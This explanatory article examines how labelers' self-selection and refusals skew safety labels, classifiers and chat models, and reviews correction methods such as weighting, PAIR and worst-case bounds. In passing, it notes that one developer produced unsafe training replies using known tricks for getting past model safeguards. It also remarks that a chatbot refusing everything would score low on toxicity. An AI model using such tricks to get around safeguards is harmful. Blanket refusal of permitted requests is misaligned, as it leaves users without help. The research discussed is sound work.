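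Members of a targeted group often disagree, and those who agree to label are self-selected too. For their study of reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues received 54 applications from members of the targeted communities, but only 21 people completed the task. The researchers had also screened out anyone who wasn't comfortable with the task. A collector who gives each such labeler 11 votes also multiplies any bias in how they were selected.

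Another option is to record how much people care. In a follow-up to its survey, OpenAI had participants rate possible features of a reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). A small group with strong feelings could then outweigh a large one that cares little, without the collector naming any group in advance. But people use such scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can answer 10 every time.

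### Experts disagree too

Experts seem a good choice when a mistake could be dangerous and most people don't know the right answer, but they can disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health after spending 90 minutes going through the scales and practicing together. Their agreement on the eight qualities they rated ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed more about replies that might encourage suicide than about replies to people with ADHD.

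Part of the reason may be that many of the replies were similar, since this measure falls when there is little difference to detect. But the psychiatrists also had different standards. One gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for being clear about the chatbot's limits, because so few reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average scores on this quality were 1.7 points apart, so a developer who could afford only one of them would have to choose which standard the labels followed.

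Expert knowledge can cause mistakes. Díaz and colleagues cite research in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true.

Experts don't always disagree this much. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians sorted replies into a few categories, such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who apparently weren't experts then applied the criteria with substantial agreement. A developer may therefore need clinicians more for writing the criteria than for labeling. But if the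 clinicians are as divided as Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, the criteria will depend on which of them the developer asks.

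## What a skewed pool does to the trained system

A developer who has chosen a target population still needs to know whether a skewed pool changes what a classifier blocks or how a chatbot replies. That depends partly on how the developer combines the labels, because a majority vote can hide a difference of opinion or let it reverse the label.

### Which labels flip

In the imagined town, strict people make up half the adults but only a quarter of the labeler pool. If 90% of strict people and 30% of lenient people would flag a veiled threat, then 60% of the town would flag it, and a vote of the whole town would label it harmful. But only 45% of the pool would flag it (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30%), so the pool's majority would label it harmless.

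| Message | Strict people | Lenient people | Town | Pool | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open death threat | 98% | 94% | 96% | 95% | Harmful in both |
| Veiled threat | 90% | 30% | 60% | 45% | Harmful in the town, harmless in the pool |
| Rude joke | 30% | 10% | 20% | 15% | Harmless in both |

The share of the pool that would flag a message is lower than the town's share by a quarter of the gap between the strict and lenient people's shares. The label flips only if the town's share is above 50% by less than that amount, so broad agreement prevents a flip. If more than two thirds of the town would flag a message, more than half of this pool would too, even if every strict person flagged it and all the dissent came from lenient people.

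With only a few labels per message, chance also affects the majority label. If three people judge the veiled threat, the majority flags it about 65% of the time when they come from the town at random and about 43% of the time when they come from the pool. With 101 people, the figures are about 98% and 16%. Collecting more labels per message from the pool therefore makes its wrong answer more consistent.

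The developer could instead train on the share of labelers who flagged each message. The veiled threat would then score 45% when it should score 60%, which is still too low but much closer than a label of "harmless".

### Simulated moderator pools

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) estimated how a labeler pool's make-up affects what people see online. They used an existing dataset in which 16,221 US respondents from Mechanical Turk had judged 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with about five people per comment. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4 and said whether to keep it, remove it or decide based on the context. Only "should be removed" counted as a vote for removal, and it made up 15% of the judgments.

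On 54,910 comments, more than half the total, all the respondents made the same decision about removal, so selecting only some of them would not change the outcome. But five people can agree by chance. If 10% of Americans would remove a comment, five random Americans would all keep it 59% of the time, so some of these comments would probably divide a larger group.

The groups differed modestly on the other comments. After adjusting for age, education, politics and the other traits, Chen and Lee estimated a 33% chance that a woman would want a comment removed and a 30% chance that a man would. The estimates were 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31% for others. They were 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for White respondents. The order of the Asian and Black groups is uncertain, because the regression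 estimates in the supplement put Black respondents higher. Although women wanted more comments removed, they rated the same comments as very slightly less toxic than men did.

Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. They drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen make-up, collected the comments its members had rated, and let one member's recorded judgment decide whether each comment stayed visible. For each group of users, they calculated how much the average toxicity of the visible comments fell, as rated by that group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each make-up.

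The reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12% as men's share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%. More realistic pools produced smaller differences. A pool that matched the US population gave reductions of 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A pool that matched the gender, age and education of Reddit's volunteer moderators, 76% of whom are men, gave reductions of 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

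A representative pool didn't protect every group equally. Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups in all four realistic pools, at 10.6% to 13.5%. The reduction for LGB users was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. They caught up only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool; they were 6% of the survey that Chen and Lee used to represent the country.

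Chen and Lee also tested rules for combining several people's judgments. The table shows the difference in toxicity reduction between two groups of users, in percentage points, as the first group's share of the pool rises from 10% to 90%. A negative number means the first group is less protected.

| Rule for removing a comment | Women minus men | LGB minus others | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
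| One reviewer decides | −3.7 to +8.3 | −5.9 to +4.8 | −5.4 to +6.0 |
| Three of five reviewers agree | −3.0 to +8.1 | −5.9 to +2.9 | −5.7 to +4.8 |
| Any one of five reviewers objects | −11.9 to +21.1 | −13.8 to +18.6 | −11.7 to +20.5 |

Majority voting magnifies a difference when reviewers are evenly divided on a comment, but it didn't magnify the overall effect here, presumably because few comments were close to an even split. It also made parity harder for small groups to reach. To reach it under the three-of-five rule, LGB people had to make up roughly 70% of the pool, and Black people roughly 60%. The pool's composition mattered much more when any one reviewer could remove a comment.

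### What the simulation leaves open

Part of the apparent advantage of having one's own group in the pool may come from the method. Respondents rated each comment's toxicity and also decided whether it should be removed. About three quarters of the comments that Black respondents rated had a rating from only one of them. When that person was the moderator, the simulation compared their removal decision with their own toxicity rating. People tend to remove what they find toxic, so even a randomly chosen group would look better protected as its share of the pool grew.

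This could also explain why Hispanic users had a reduction of 26.6% with the representative pool, the largest of any group, but only about 15% with two of the other pools. Hispanic people made up 3% of the respondents, so the simulation had to draw on them heavily to make them 14% of the representative pool.

The rules that use several reviewers reduce this overlap but may not remove its effects. Since few people had judged each comment, Chen and Lee trained a model to estimate the missing removal decisions. They then adjusted the estimates to match the observed relationship between each group's decisions and its toxicity ratings. That relationship may itself reflect the overlap. The estimates may also err in the other direction, since on the most toxic comments they recovered only 69–81% of the observed gaps between groups.

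The respondents were volunteers from Mechanical Turk, so people who would refuse to read comments from 4chan are missing from both the simulated moderators and the users whose protection Chen and Lee measured. Their "representative" pool matches the country's demographics but not its tolerance for abuse. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of having too many men in a pool than about the effect of having too few people like Ruth.

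The simulation also didn't include training a content classifier on the moderators' decisions, which removed comments directly. A classifier might reduce some differences between pools because it learns patterns across many comments rather than copying each label.

### Classifiers trained on different groups' labels

Researchers have tested this by training classifiers on labels from different groups. An early example, *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labeled for toxicity by ten crowd workers. It trained 30 classifiers, ten on men's labels, ten on women's labels and ten on a balanced mix.

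The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), women rated these Wikipedia comments as less toxic than men did on average. A mostly male pool would therefore have made these labels stricter, but it would have made the labels in Chen and Lee's data more lenient.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, used another set of labels from the same Wikipedia project, these marking whether a comment was a personal attack. They compared men with women, native with non-native English speakers, people over 30 with people under 30, and people with more than a high-school education with everyone else. Within each comparison, only the labelers differed; the comments were the same. They trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels, using six labels per comment.

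Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels performed about equally well, but the other three comparisons showed clear differences. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels caught more of the attacks than those trained on non-native speakers' labels, and wrongly flagged harmless comments about as often. Measured against labels from a mixed group, they scored 0.82 and 0.76 respectively, where 1 is perfect.

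Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels also did better when tested on non-native speakers' labels (0.82 against 0.79). Knowledge of English is a more likely explanation than a difference in standards, which should have made each group's classifier best at predicting that group's labels. If a pool has too few native speakers, its labelers may miss some insults, and the classifier then never learns them.

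These experiments were small. The comparison by language used about 2,000 training comments, and all 20 classifiers in a group trained on the same ones. Al Kuwatly and colleagues' statistical tests treat the classifiers as separate pieces of evidence, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

### Chat models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with chat models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 Americans and Germans through Prolific to rate 1,761 replies to prompts about gender, some of which came from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming dataset. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on men's ratings and, separately, on an equal number of women's ratings.

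The models trained on women's ratings wrote replies that were less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings, by about 3.5 percentage points. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points compared with no such training, so collecting ratings at all mattered much more than whether men or women gave them. But the experiment compared raters by gender, not by their willingness to read harmful content, and a pool that differed from the public in its tolerance for abuse could have a larger effect.

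Conservatives rated the original replies as more emotionally aware (better at responding to someone's feelings) than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher than White participants did. Yet models trained on these more generous ratings later scored about five points lower for emotional awareness, presumably because ratings from people who are already satisfied change a model less. Labelers who aren't bothered by insults might likewise leave a chatbot's insults uncorrected.

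Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining the toxicity ratings. Raters disagreed to some degree about 85% of the replies.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average rating for each reply | 22.9 points |
| The majority rating | 15.8 points |
| The first rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

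Some of these differences probably come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one per reply, while requiring full agreement discarded most of the replies. But averaging and majority voting both left one rating per reply, and averaging still did much better, so majority voting evidently discarded useful information about how bad each reply was.

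Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a model is closer to the public's view. A chatbot that refused every request would have very low toxicity. The toxicity scores also came from another model, GPT-4o-mini, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

The effects of a skewed pool are harder to find in models already in use. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that preference models reward with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups' opinions poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that chat models from several developers protect some demographic groups better than others. It suggests gaps in the training data as the simplest explanation, though this couldn't be checked from the models' behavior. Neither study shows that labelers' self-selection caused these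 problems, because a model can also learn stereotypes from ordinary training text.

Adding a missing group's views may work better for some groups than for others. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups. The same amount of training brought the models closer to some groups than to others. It also changed how readily the models agreed with users regardless of the facts, and this effect differed between groups too. A developer who broadens a pool should therefore check for this change as well as whether the model now matches the added group.

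### When models write the labels

Developers increasingly use models to write or check safety labels. This removes some problems with human pools, since a model doesn't quit because of what it reads, and nobody has to read abuse to produce the label. But the model may still inherit its standard of harm from earlier labelers or follow that of whoever wrote its instructions. A developer might also hope to dilute a human pool's bias by mixing in large numbers of model-written labels.

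The imagined town can illustrate all three possibilities. The town flags 40% of messages and the self-selected pool flags 30%. The developer now collects nine labels from a model for every one from the pool.

| Source of the model's standard | Model's flag rate | Flag rate of the combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier labels from the same pool | 30% | 30% |
| Instructions from a strict policy author | 55% | 52.5% |
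| Labels from a balanced sample of the town | 40% | 39% |

Adding model-written labels dilutes the pool's bias only if the model doesn't share it. If the model has the same bias, a dataset ten times as large will be just as biased. Human labels can also matter more than their share of the dataset suggests. If the developer keeps revising the model's instructions until its answers match those of 200 people, the model may reproduce their bias in every label it writes.

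People still do a good deal of this work. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which includes among workers' tasks choosing between replies, evaluating safety and adversarial testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with models on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Not all of these exchanges were safety tasks, and an exchange isn't the same as a label.

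The human share of the final training data is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists both preference data and data written by other models but doesn't give the proportion of either. Even a small human share would matter a great deal if people decided the borderline cases rather than only the easy ones.

Some developers leave people out of particular steps. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), chip company Nvidia's technical report on an open model, describes pairs of better and worse replies used for safety training. Five open models wrote the replies, and filters sorted them. For harmful prompts, the worse reply was an unsafe one, which the developers obtained either with known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards or with a moderation classifier that picked out harmful answers. For harmless prompts, the worse reply was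 an unnecessary refusal.

Self-selection among earlier labelers could still affect this step, even though no labeler could skip or quit it. If the moderation classifier had learned from a lenient pool, it would accept some replies that most of the public would call harmful, and the new chatbot would learn to prefer them. Using five models to write replies adds variety but doesn't correct this bias, because the same classifier filters every reply.

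In other projects, the policy author's view largely replaces the pool's. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, used GPT-4o to judge whether models' replies were safe. Eighteen bilingual people checked 3,000 of the replies, or 5%, using guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. Their agreement with GPT-4o beyond chance was 0.64 out of 1. This is a reasonable check of whether GPT-4o followed the instructions, but it can't show whether people in South Asia would define safe and unsafe the same way, because the checkers applied the same definitions as GPT-4o.

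Model judges don't seem to favor the same demographic groups in every dataset. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models leaned slightly toward majority groups in some datasets and toward minority groups in others. Even when the difference was significant, the chance of a model agreeing with a given group was between 46% and 55%. The choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of the item predicted agreement better than demographics did. This is some evidence against a general demographic bias, but it doesn't show whether models share the standards of people who accept work with harmful content.

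Models can also have their own pattern of strictness. *StereoTales* (2026) compared several models' ratings of 1,580 stereotypes with those of 247 people in the UK. The average ratings correlated at 0.64. Overall, the models rated the stereotypes as slightly less harmful than people did, but they rated gender stereotypes as more harmful, so no single change to a cut-off could correct both differences.

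The models in *StereoTales* also disagreed with one another less than people did. Five models may therefore give less varied judgments than five people, and their agreement could make a disputed label look settled.

A developer might try to restore the missing views by telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this for ratings of offensiveness, intimacy and politeness. The instructions mostly shifted all the ratings up or down. For politeness, this brought the models closer to people's ratings, because the models had started too low. But only 5 of the 11 demographic profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average person, about as many as expected by chance. A model told to answer as Ruth might therefore become stricter without flagging the messages she would flag.

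## Detecting and correcting a skewed pool

If a person has declined to read some of the material, a collector can still ask them questions without showing it to them. Telling a model to answer as that person is a poor substitute. The collector can use the person's answers to find out whether the pool is skewed and sometimes to correct it.

### Questions for everyone, before the opt-in choice

The collector can put a few short judgment questions in the invitation, before anyone decides whether to see harmful content. The questions describe a situation without reproducing it. For example, one might ask whether it is harmful to use an ethnic insult as a joke among coworkers. Everyone who answers gets a small payment, including people who then turn down the job.

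Suppose strict people in the imagined town call 48% of these situations harmful and lenient people call 16% harmful. The whole town averages 32%, but the labelers average only 24% because three quarters of them are lenient. The collector can tell from this gap that the labelers are more lenient than the town.

The early questions are useful only if they predict how people label real messages. The collector can check this among the people who accept the job. If those who flagged more of the early questions don't also flag more real messages, a reassuring average on the early questions is weak evidence that the pool isn't skewed.

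People who never open the invitation are still missing. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of two kinds of nonparticipants in a Norwegian survey: people who saw the invitation and declined, and people who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. A collector could learn about people who never see the invitation by asking the same early questions in a good general survey, though general surveys have errors too. Course slides by Eckman and colleagues reproduce a 2016 comparison in which estimates from online survey samples differed from 20 known figures by an average of 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points.

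Once the work starts, the collector should log every refusal, skip and exit, and the message on screen at the time. Survey researchers call such records paradata. Eckman and colleagues recommend keeping them, for example to identify people who rush, but warn that the records raise privacy concerns. A button for giving a reason would also help, since skipping a message because it is upsetting has different implications from skipping it because it is in an unfamiliar dialect.

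### Random differences in pay or warnings

A collector can also test for selection bias by randomly varying the pay it offers people. The groups are alike on average before they hear the offer. If more people accept the higher offer and that group flags at a different rate, participation must be related to judgment, provided that the pay itself doesn't change how people label.

Dutz and colleagues used this test in Norway in the spring of 2020, just after the first Covid lockdown. The national statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to an online survey about work. Some had no chance of a prize, while others had up to a 10% chance of winning a card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% among people with no chance of a prize and 51.6% among those with the highest chance. Of the participants, 7.5% in the first group and 10.4% in the second had applied for unemployment benefits.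 Because the agency had assigned the groups at random, this difference was evidence of selection bias.

The same data give the extra participants' average flag rate. Suppose higher pay in the imagined town raises the number of labelers from 400 to 500 and the pool's flag rate from 30% to 34%. If everyone who would work for the lower pay would also work for the higher pay, the 100 extra people must have flagged 50% on average, because (500 × 34% − 400 × 30%) ÷ 100 = 50%.

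The collector would need about 325 labelers at each pay rate to have an 80% chance of detecting that four-point difference, however many messages each person labels. A small project could therefore find no difference even if its pool is badly skewed. Even in a large project, finding no difference tells the collector only about people whose decision depends on the pay, and not about someone like Ruth, who might refuse at any rate.

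Higher pay might also make people more careful, and a stronger warning might make them look harder for harm. The collector can limit both effects by varying only the initial offer, then giving everyone who accepts the same full warning and the higher rate of pay. This is also fairer to people doing the same job.

A more direct test of an opt-in rule would let a randomly chosen group of people pick a different topic. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) analyzes a survey of Americans that did this. Half the sample went straight to questions about politics, and 61% of them answered a question about voting. The other half could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and 22% of them answered the same question. A collector could similarly offer some labelers a choice between hate speech and product reviews.

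### Worst-case bounds

Even a collector who knows nothing about the people who refused can calculate the lowest and highest possible flag rates for everyone invited. In the town, 40% take part and flag 30% of the messages. If the other 60% would flag nothing, the town's rate is 0.4 × 30% = 12%. If they would flag everything, it is 12% + 60% = 72%. The true rate, 40%, lies between these bounds.

The width of this range always equals the share of people who are missing. Dutz and colleagues calculated a range of 30% to 83% for employment before the lockdown, and the true figure, according to government records, was 57%. Using the random differences in prizes narrowed the range only to 34–83%. For a pool of a few hundred labelers used to represent a whole country, the range would be almost 0–100%.

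The calculation is more useful in reverse. The town's flag rate would exceed 50% only if the people who refused flagged more than 63% of the messages, over twice the pool's rate. A collector can then judge whether so large a difference is plausible.

A collector can also calculate bounds when people skip a message. In the earlier example, ten people read a threat. Three flagged it, four didn't and three skipped it, so the share who thought it was a threat is between 30% and 60%. Given that range, the collector might send the message to more people instead of recording it as harmless.

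Following up some of the people who refused narrows the range considerably. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (2017) develops this approach for experiments that lose participants. The researcher picks a random sample of the missing people, tries much harder to reach them, and applies worst-case bounds only to those who still don't answer. Suppose a collector in the town follows up a random sample of refusers and 80% of them answer, flagging 47% on average. The town's rate must then be between about 34% and 46%, plus or minus a few points for chance, which reduces the width of the range from 60 points to 12.

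When a collector follows up with people who refused to label certain messages, they shouldn't have to read those messages, so they would have to judge something milder. The collector then has to estimate how they would have judged the originals.

### Weighting, step by step

To weight a pool, the collector chooses a trait, finds each group's share of the target population and divides it by the group's share of the pool:

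weight = share of the population ÷ share of the pool

Strict people make up 50% of the town and 25% of the pool, so each gets a weight of 2. Lenient people make up 50% of the town and 75% of the pool, so each gets a weight of two thirds. The weighted flag rate is 25% × 2 × 60% plus 75% × ⅔ × 20%, or 40%, which matches the rate for the whole town.

No census records how strict people are, so a real collector has to weight by a trait that is on record, such as sex. Suppose 80% of the pool are men, and strict people are equally common among the men and women who take part, so both sexes flag 30%. Weighting women up to half the total leaves the pool's flag rate at 30% and makes the estimate less precise, as if the collector had 256 labelers instead of 400.

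Attitude questions work better, but a single question corrects little of the skew. Suppose 80% of strict people and 20% of lenient people agree that websites should remove insults. The table shows the result when the collector weights labelers by their answers.

| Trait used for weighting | Pool's flag rate (town: 40%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Sex | 30% |
| One attitude question | 33% |
| Five attitude questions of the same quality | 38% |
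| Strict or lenient | 40% |

One question removes only about a third of the bias, because the people in the pool who say "yes" still include too many lenient people. With five questions, few people end up in the wrong group, assuming that errors on different questions are unrelated, which is optimistic. To calculate the weights, the collector needs to know how the whole town would answer. The early questions provide this for everyone who opened the invitation.

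Projects often need to match the labeler pool to the population on several traits at once. The course slides list standard methods for this. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait after another until all of them match the population. Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates each small group's opinion, partly from similar groups, then combines the groups by their shares of the population. Labelers sometimes give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy, which makes either method less accurate.

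### PAIR: copying the missing labels

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting improves a trained classifier. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) calculates ordinary survey weights, multiplies them by a constant to get whole numbers, and copies each label that many times.

The researchers started with 3,000 tweets from the experiment by Kern's team, each with 15 judgments of whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. They randomly chose 12 of the 15 and calculated the share that flagged each tweet. They then invented a population that was half type A and half type B. Type A's probability of flagging a tweet was below this share, and type B's was above it by the same amount, which ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points across versions of the test.

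| Training data | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Skewed, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

In the skewed data with fewer labels, type B supplies a third of the labels but makes up half the population, so its weight is 1.5. Type A's weight is 0.75. Multiplying both weights by four thirds gives 2 for type B and 1 for type A, so PAIR adds one copy of every type B label.

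The researchers trained classifiers on 2,000 of the tweets and tested them on 500 others. They measured calibration by how close a classifier's estimated probability was to the share of people who had flagged the tweet. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which depends only on whether the classifier's yes-or-no answers are right.

PAIR worked well for offensive language. Classifiers trained on skewed data were less well calibrated, and the error grew as the difference between the two types of labeler increased. Classifiers trained on the corrected data were about as well calibrated as those trained on representative data. Accuracy hardly differed among the four datasets. A classifier that estimates a 70% chance that a text is offensive, when the right figure is 80%, still labels it offensive, so a developer who checks only accuracy can miss the effect of a skewed pool.

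For hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, the results were unstable and PAIR didn't help. The simulation is probably part of the reason. If 5% of people flagged a tweet and the types differ from this by 20 points, type B's rate is 25%, but type A's is 0% because it can't be negative. An even mix of the types then flags 12.5%, while a pool with twice as many type A labelers flags 8.3%, which is closer to the 5% that the researchers used as the correct answer. The skewed data therefore had an unfair advantage on tweets that few people flagged.

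When Eckman and colleagues kept only tweets that 40–60% of people had flagged, this problem disappeared, and PAIR improved calibration for both offensive language and hate speech. A skewed pool is also most likely to change the majority label on these tweets.

The test favored PAIR in that the recorded type explained all the systematic differences between labelers, whereas a real collector would use something more like the attitude questions. Copying labels also adds no new opinions, so if the three type B labelers for a tweet happen to be unusual, PAIR doubles their influence.

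### When weighting makes the bias worse

Dutz and colleagues could check weighted survey estimates against government records. In the group with the best chances of a prize, the survey overestimated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status increased the error to 4.6 points. Several more sophisticated methods also left substantial bias.

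Weighting can make an estimate less accurate when two biases partly cancel out. In the earlier example, the pool's youth and its tolerance for insults had opposite effects, so correcting only for age would make the flag rate five points too low. It is therefore better to compare both the weighted and unweighted results with the refusers' answers than to assume the weighted ones are better.

### When participation depends on the judgment itself

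Some methods estimate how people's judgments affect their participation, even if nobody has recorded the traits behind those judgments. They need something that changes participation without changing anyone's judgment, such as random differences in pay.

Suppose the collector in the town invites 1,000 people at the usual pay and gets 100 strict labelers and 300 lenient ones, whom the collector can tell apart by their flag rates. The collector then offers higher pay to another 1,000 people, similar on average to the first group, and gets 167 strict labelers and 375 lenient ones. The higher offer brings in two thirds more strict labelers but only a quarter more lenient ones.

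If higher pay multiplies everyone's odds of taking part by the same factor, groups with lower participation rates grow by a larger proportion. Doubling the odds raises participation from 20% to 33%, an increase of two thirds, and from 60% to 75%, an increase of a quarter. So the 100 strict labelers were 20% of the strict people invited, and the 300 lenient labelers were 60% of the lenient people invited. There were therefore 500 people in each group, and the town's flag rate is 40%. Only a factor of two makes the groups add up to 1,000.

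Bailey uses a more general version of this reasoning. In the survey about politics, 77% of those who answered were "absolutely certain" to vote. Ordinary weighting reduced this to 75%. Bailey's method reduced it to about 57%, which Bailey considers closer to typical turnout. Estimated approval of Donald Trump hardly changed overall but rose from 43% to 58% among white people in the Midwest. A labeler pool could likewise be right on average but badly wrong about one group's views.

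The method assumes that changing the offer affects people's participation in the same way regardless of how they judge content. A warning about racist abuse would probably violate this assumption, because it puts off people who have suffered such abuse more than others. A modest change in pay seems safer, but strict labelers might also care less about money. If so, the corrected figure could be less accurate than the original.

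Without an experiment, a collector can look at how reluctant participants were to take part. In *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026) used participants' ratings of their interview in the 2024 American National Election Study as a sign of reluctance. They then extended the pattern to nonparticipants, assuming these were 65% of the people invited. The estimated share of Americans who were "not satisfied at all" with life rose from 2% to 15%. Estimates of views on the death penalty and three other subjects barely changed.

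The large change for life satisfaction should be interpreted cautiously. Unhappy people may rate an interview badly because they are unhappy, even if they were willing to take part. Similarly, a strict labeler might rate a task badly because its messages were vile. The number of reminders someone needed before accepting might be a better sign of reluctance.

*A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the differences between people who answer early and late to estimate the views of those who never answer. But in Norway, reminders and higher prizes changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so people who respond late may differ from those who refuse outright.

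A developer who can't estimate the bias can still train a model to withstand a limited amount of it. In *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022), the developer chooses a number, Γ, as the limit on how far unrecorded traits might change someone's chance of being in the data. If Γ is 2, the chance could be anywhere from half to twice what the recorded traits suggest. That range would cover the imagined town, where strict people are half as likely as the average person to take part and lenient people are 1.5 times as likely. Training then minimizes the model's worst-case error within that limit.

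Sahoo and colleagues trained models on an online survey with a 2–10% response rate to predict mental health scores, and tested them on a telephone survey with a 44% response rate. The method reduced errors on the telephone survey and increased them on the online one. When Γ was too large, errors on the telephone survey rose again. The developer can't use the data to choose the value of Γ, but could use a small study of people who declined to take part.

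In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) estimate how badly a finished model might perform in the target population. Their method needs population averages for all the traits that might affect selection. Medical researchers may have these for age or disability, but nobody publishes an average for tolerance of abusive content.

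### Quotas and models of individual labelers

A quota sets the mix of labelers during recruitment, so the collector gets additional opinions instead of copies of existing ones. But a collector can fill quotas only with people the platform can supply. Suvarna and colleagues, who split each post's labels evenly between members of the targeted group and outsiders, chose eight groups partly because Prolific had enough members of each. Like weights, quotas also don't correct for self-selection within a group. If a collector fills a quota for women with women who don't mind abuse, the pool is still too lenient.

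A quota based on the early questions would be better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, used six labelers and names their political leanings as a possible source of bias. It similarly recommends that future studies balance their pools by politics at the screening stage.

Another approach is to train a model to predict each labeler's answer separately. Chance and colleagues mention several such methods, which use labelers' past answers or demographic traits. The developer can then combine the predictions in any proportions. For the veiled threat that 90% of strict people and 30% of lenient people would flag, weighting the two groups equally gives 60%, even if only lenient people labeled that message.

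These models keep a minority's view from disappearing in a majority vote, but they can't supply a view that nobody in the pool holds. Skipped messages are also a problem, because if a labeler skips the worst threats, the model has to estimate that person's view of them from their labels on milder ones.

### Protecting labelers without losing their views

Trying to remove the bias from an opt-in rule by making everyone read everything would hurt the people the rule protects, and it might not improve the labels. People who can't refuse may rush or quit, so the selection would happen later. Several less harmful measures can reduce the conflict between protecting labelers and including their views.

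Narrower content filters let people avoid one subject and still label others. But they can also remove most of the people who know a subject best, as in the earlier example of racist abuse, where 20 of the 100 people who had experienced it took the task. Weighting each of those 20 about four and a half times as heavily as anyone else brings the flag rate from 40.7% back to 43%. But if they are more tolerant than the 80 who stayed away and flag only 55%, the corrected rate is 41.5%. This correction also requires the collector to ask about past abuse, and people should be free not to answer.

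Exposure limits reduce the harm to each labeler and the influence of those who can read abuse all day. Suppose the town's 100 strict labelers each stop after 10 messages, while the 300 lenient ones each label 100. The combined flag rate is then 21%, compared with 30% if everyone stops after 10. The limit removes the bias caused by how long people stay, but doesn't correct for who joined.

A limit might also attract people who would accept ten unpleasant messages but not a full day of them. None of the projects described here tested this. The disadvantages are that the collector has to train many more labelers and more people see some harmful content.

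Task design can also limit exposure. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of Reddit comments, the first few questions screened out comments that were clearly harmless or merely rude, so students answered the detailed questions only about the rest. They could stop at any point if the material became too much.

Better pay and support make the work less harmful for people who accept it, even if they don't change the labels. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of hostile and supportive language online, researchers hired four part-time workers at $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week. Workers paid by the hour don't lose money when they pause after a disturbing text, if the employer counts the pause as work. Access to counseling should help too.

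Higher pay is a less reliable way to correct the pool. In Norway, prizes attracted more participants but made the group less representative. Participants with no chance of a prize had earned 18% more than the population average before the lockdown, while those with the best chances had earned 30% more. Extra pay can also tempt people to read material that will hurt them.

Collectors can get the views of people who refuse to label some messages by showing them milder versions. A collector might replace slurs with a neutral description or blur a picture. Labelers willing to see the originals judge both versions, and the rest judge only the milder ones.

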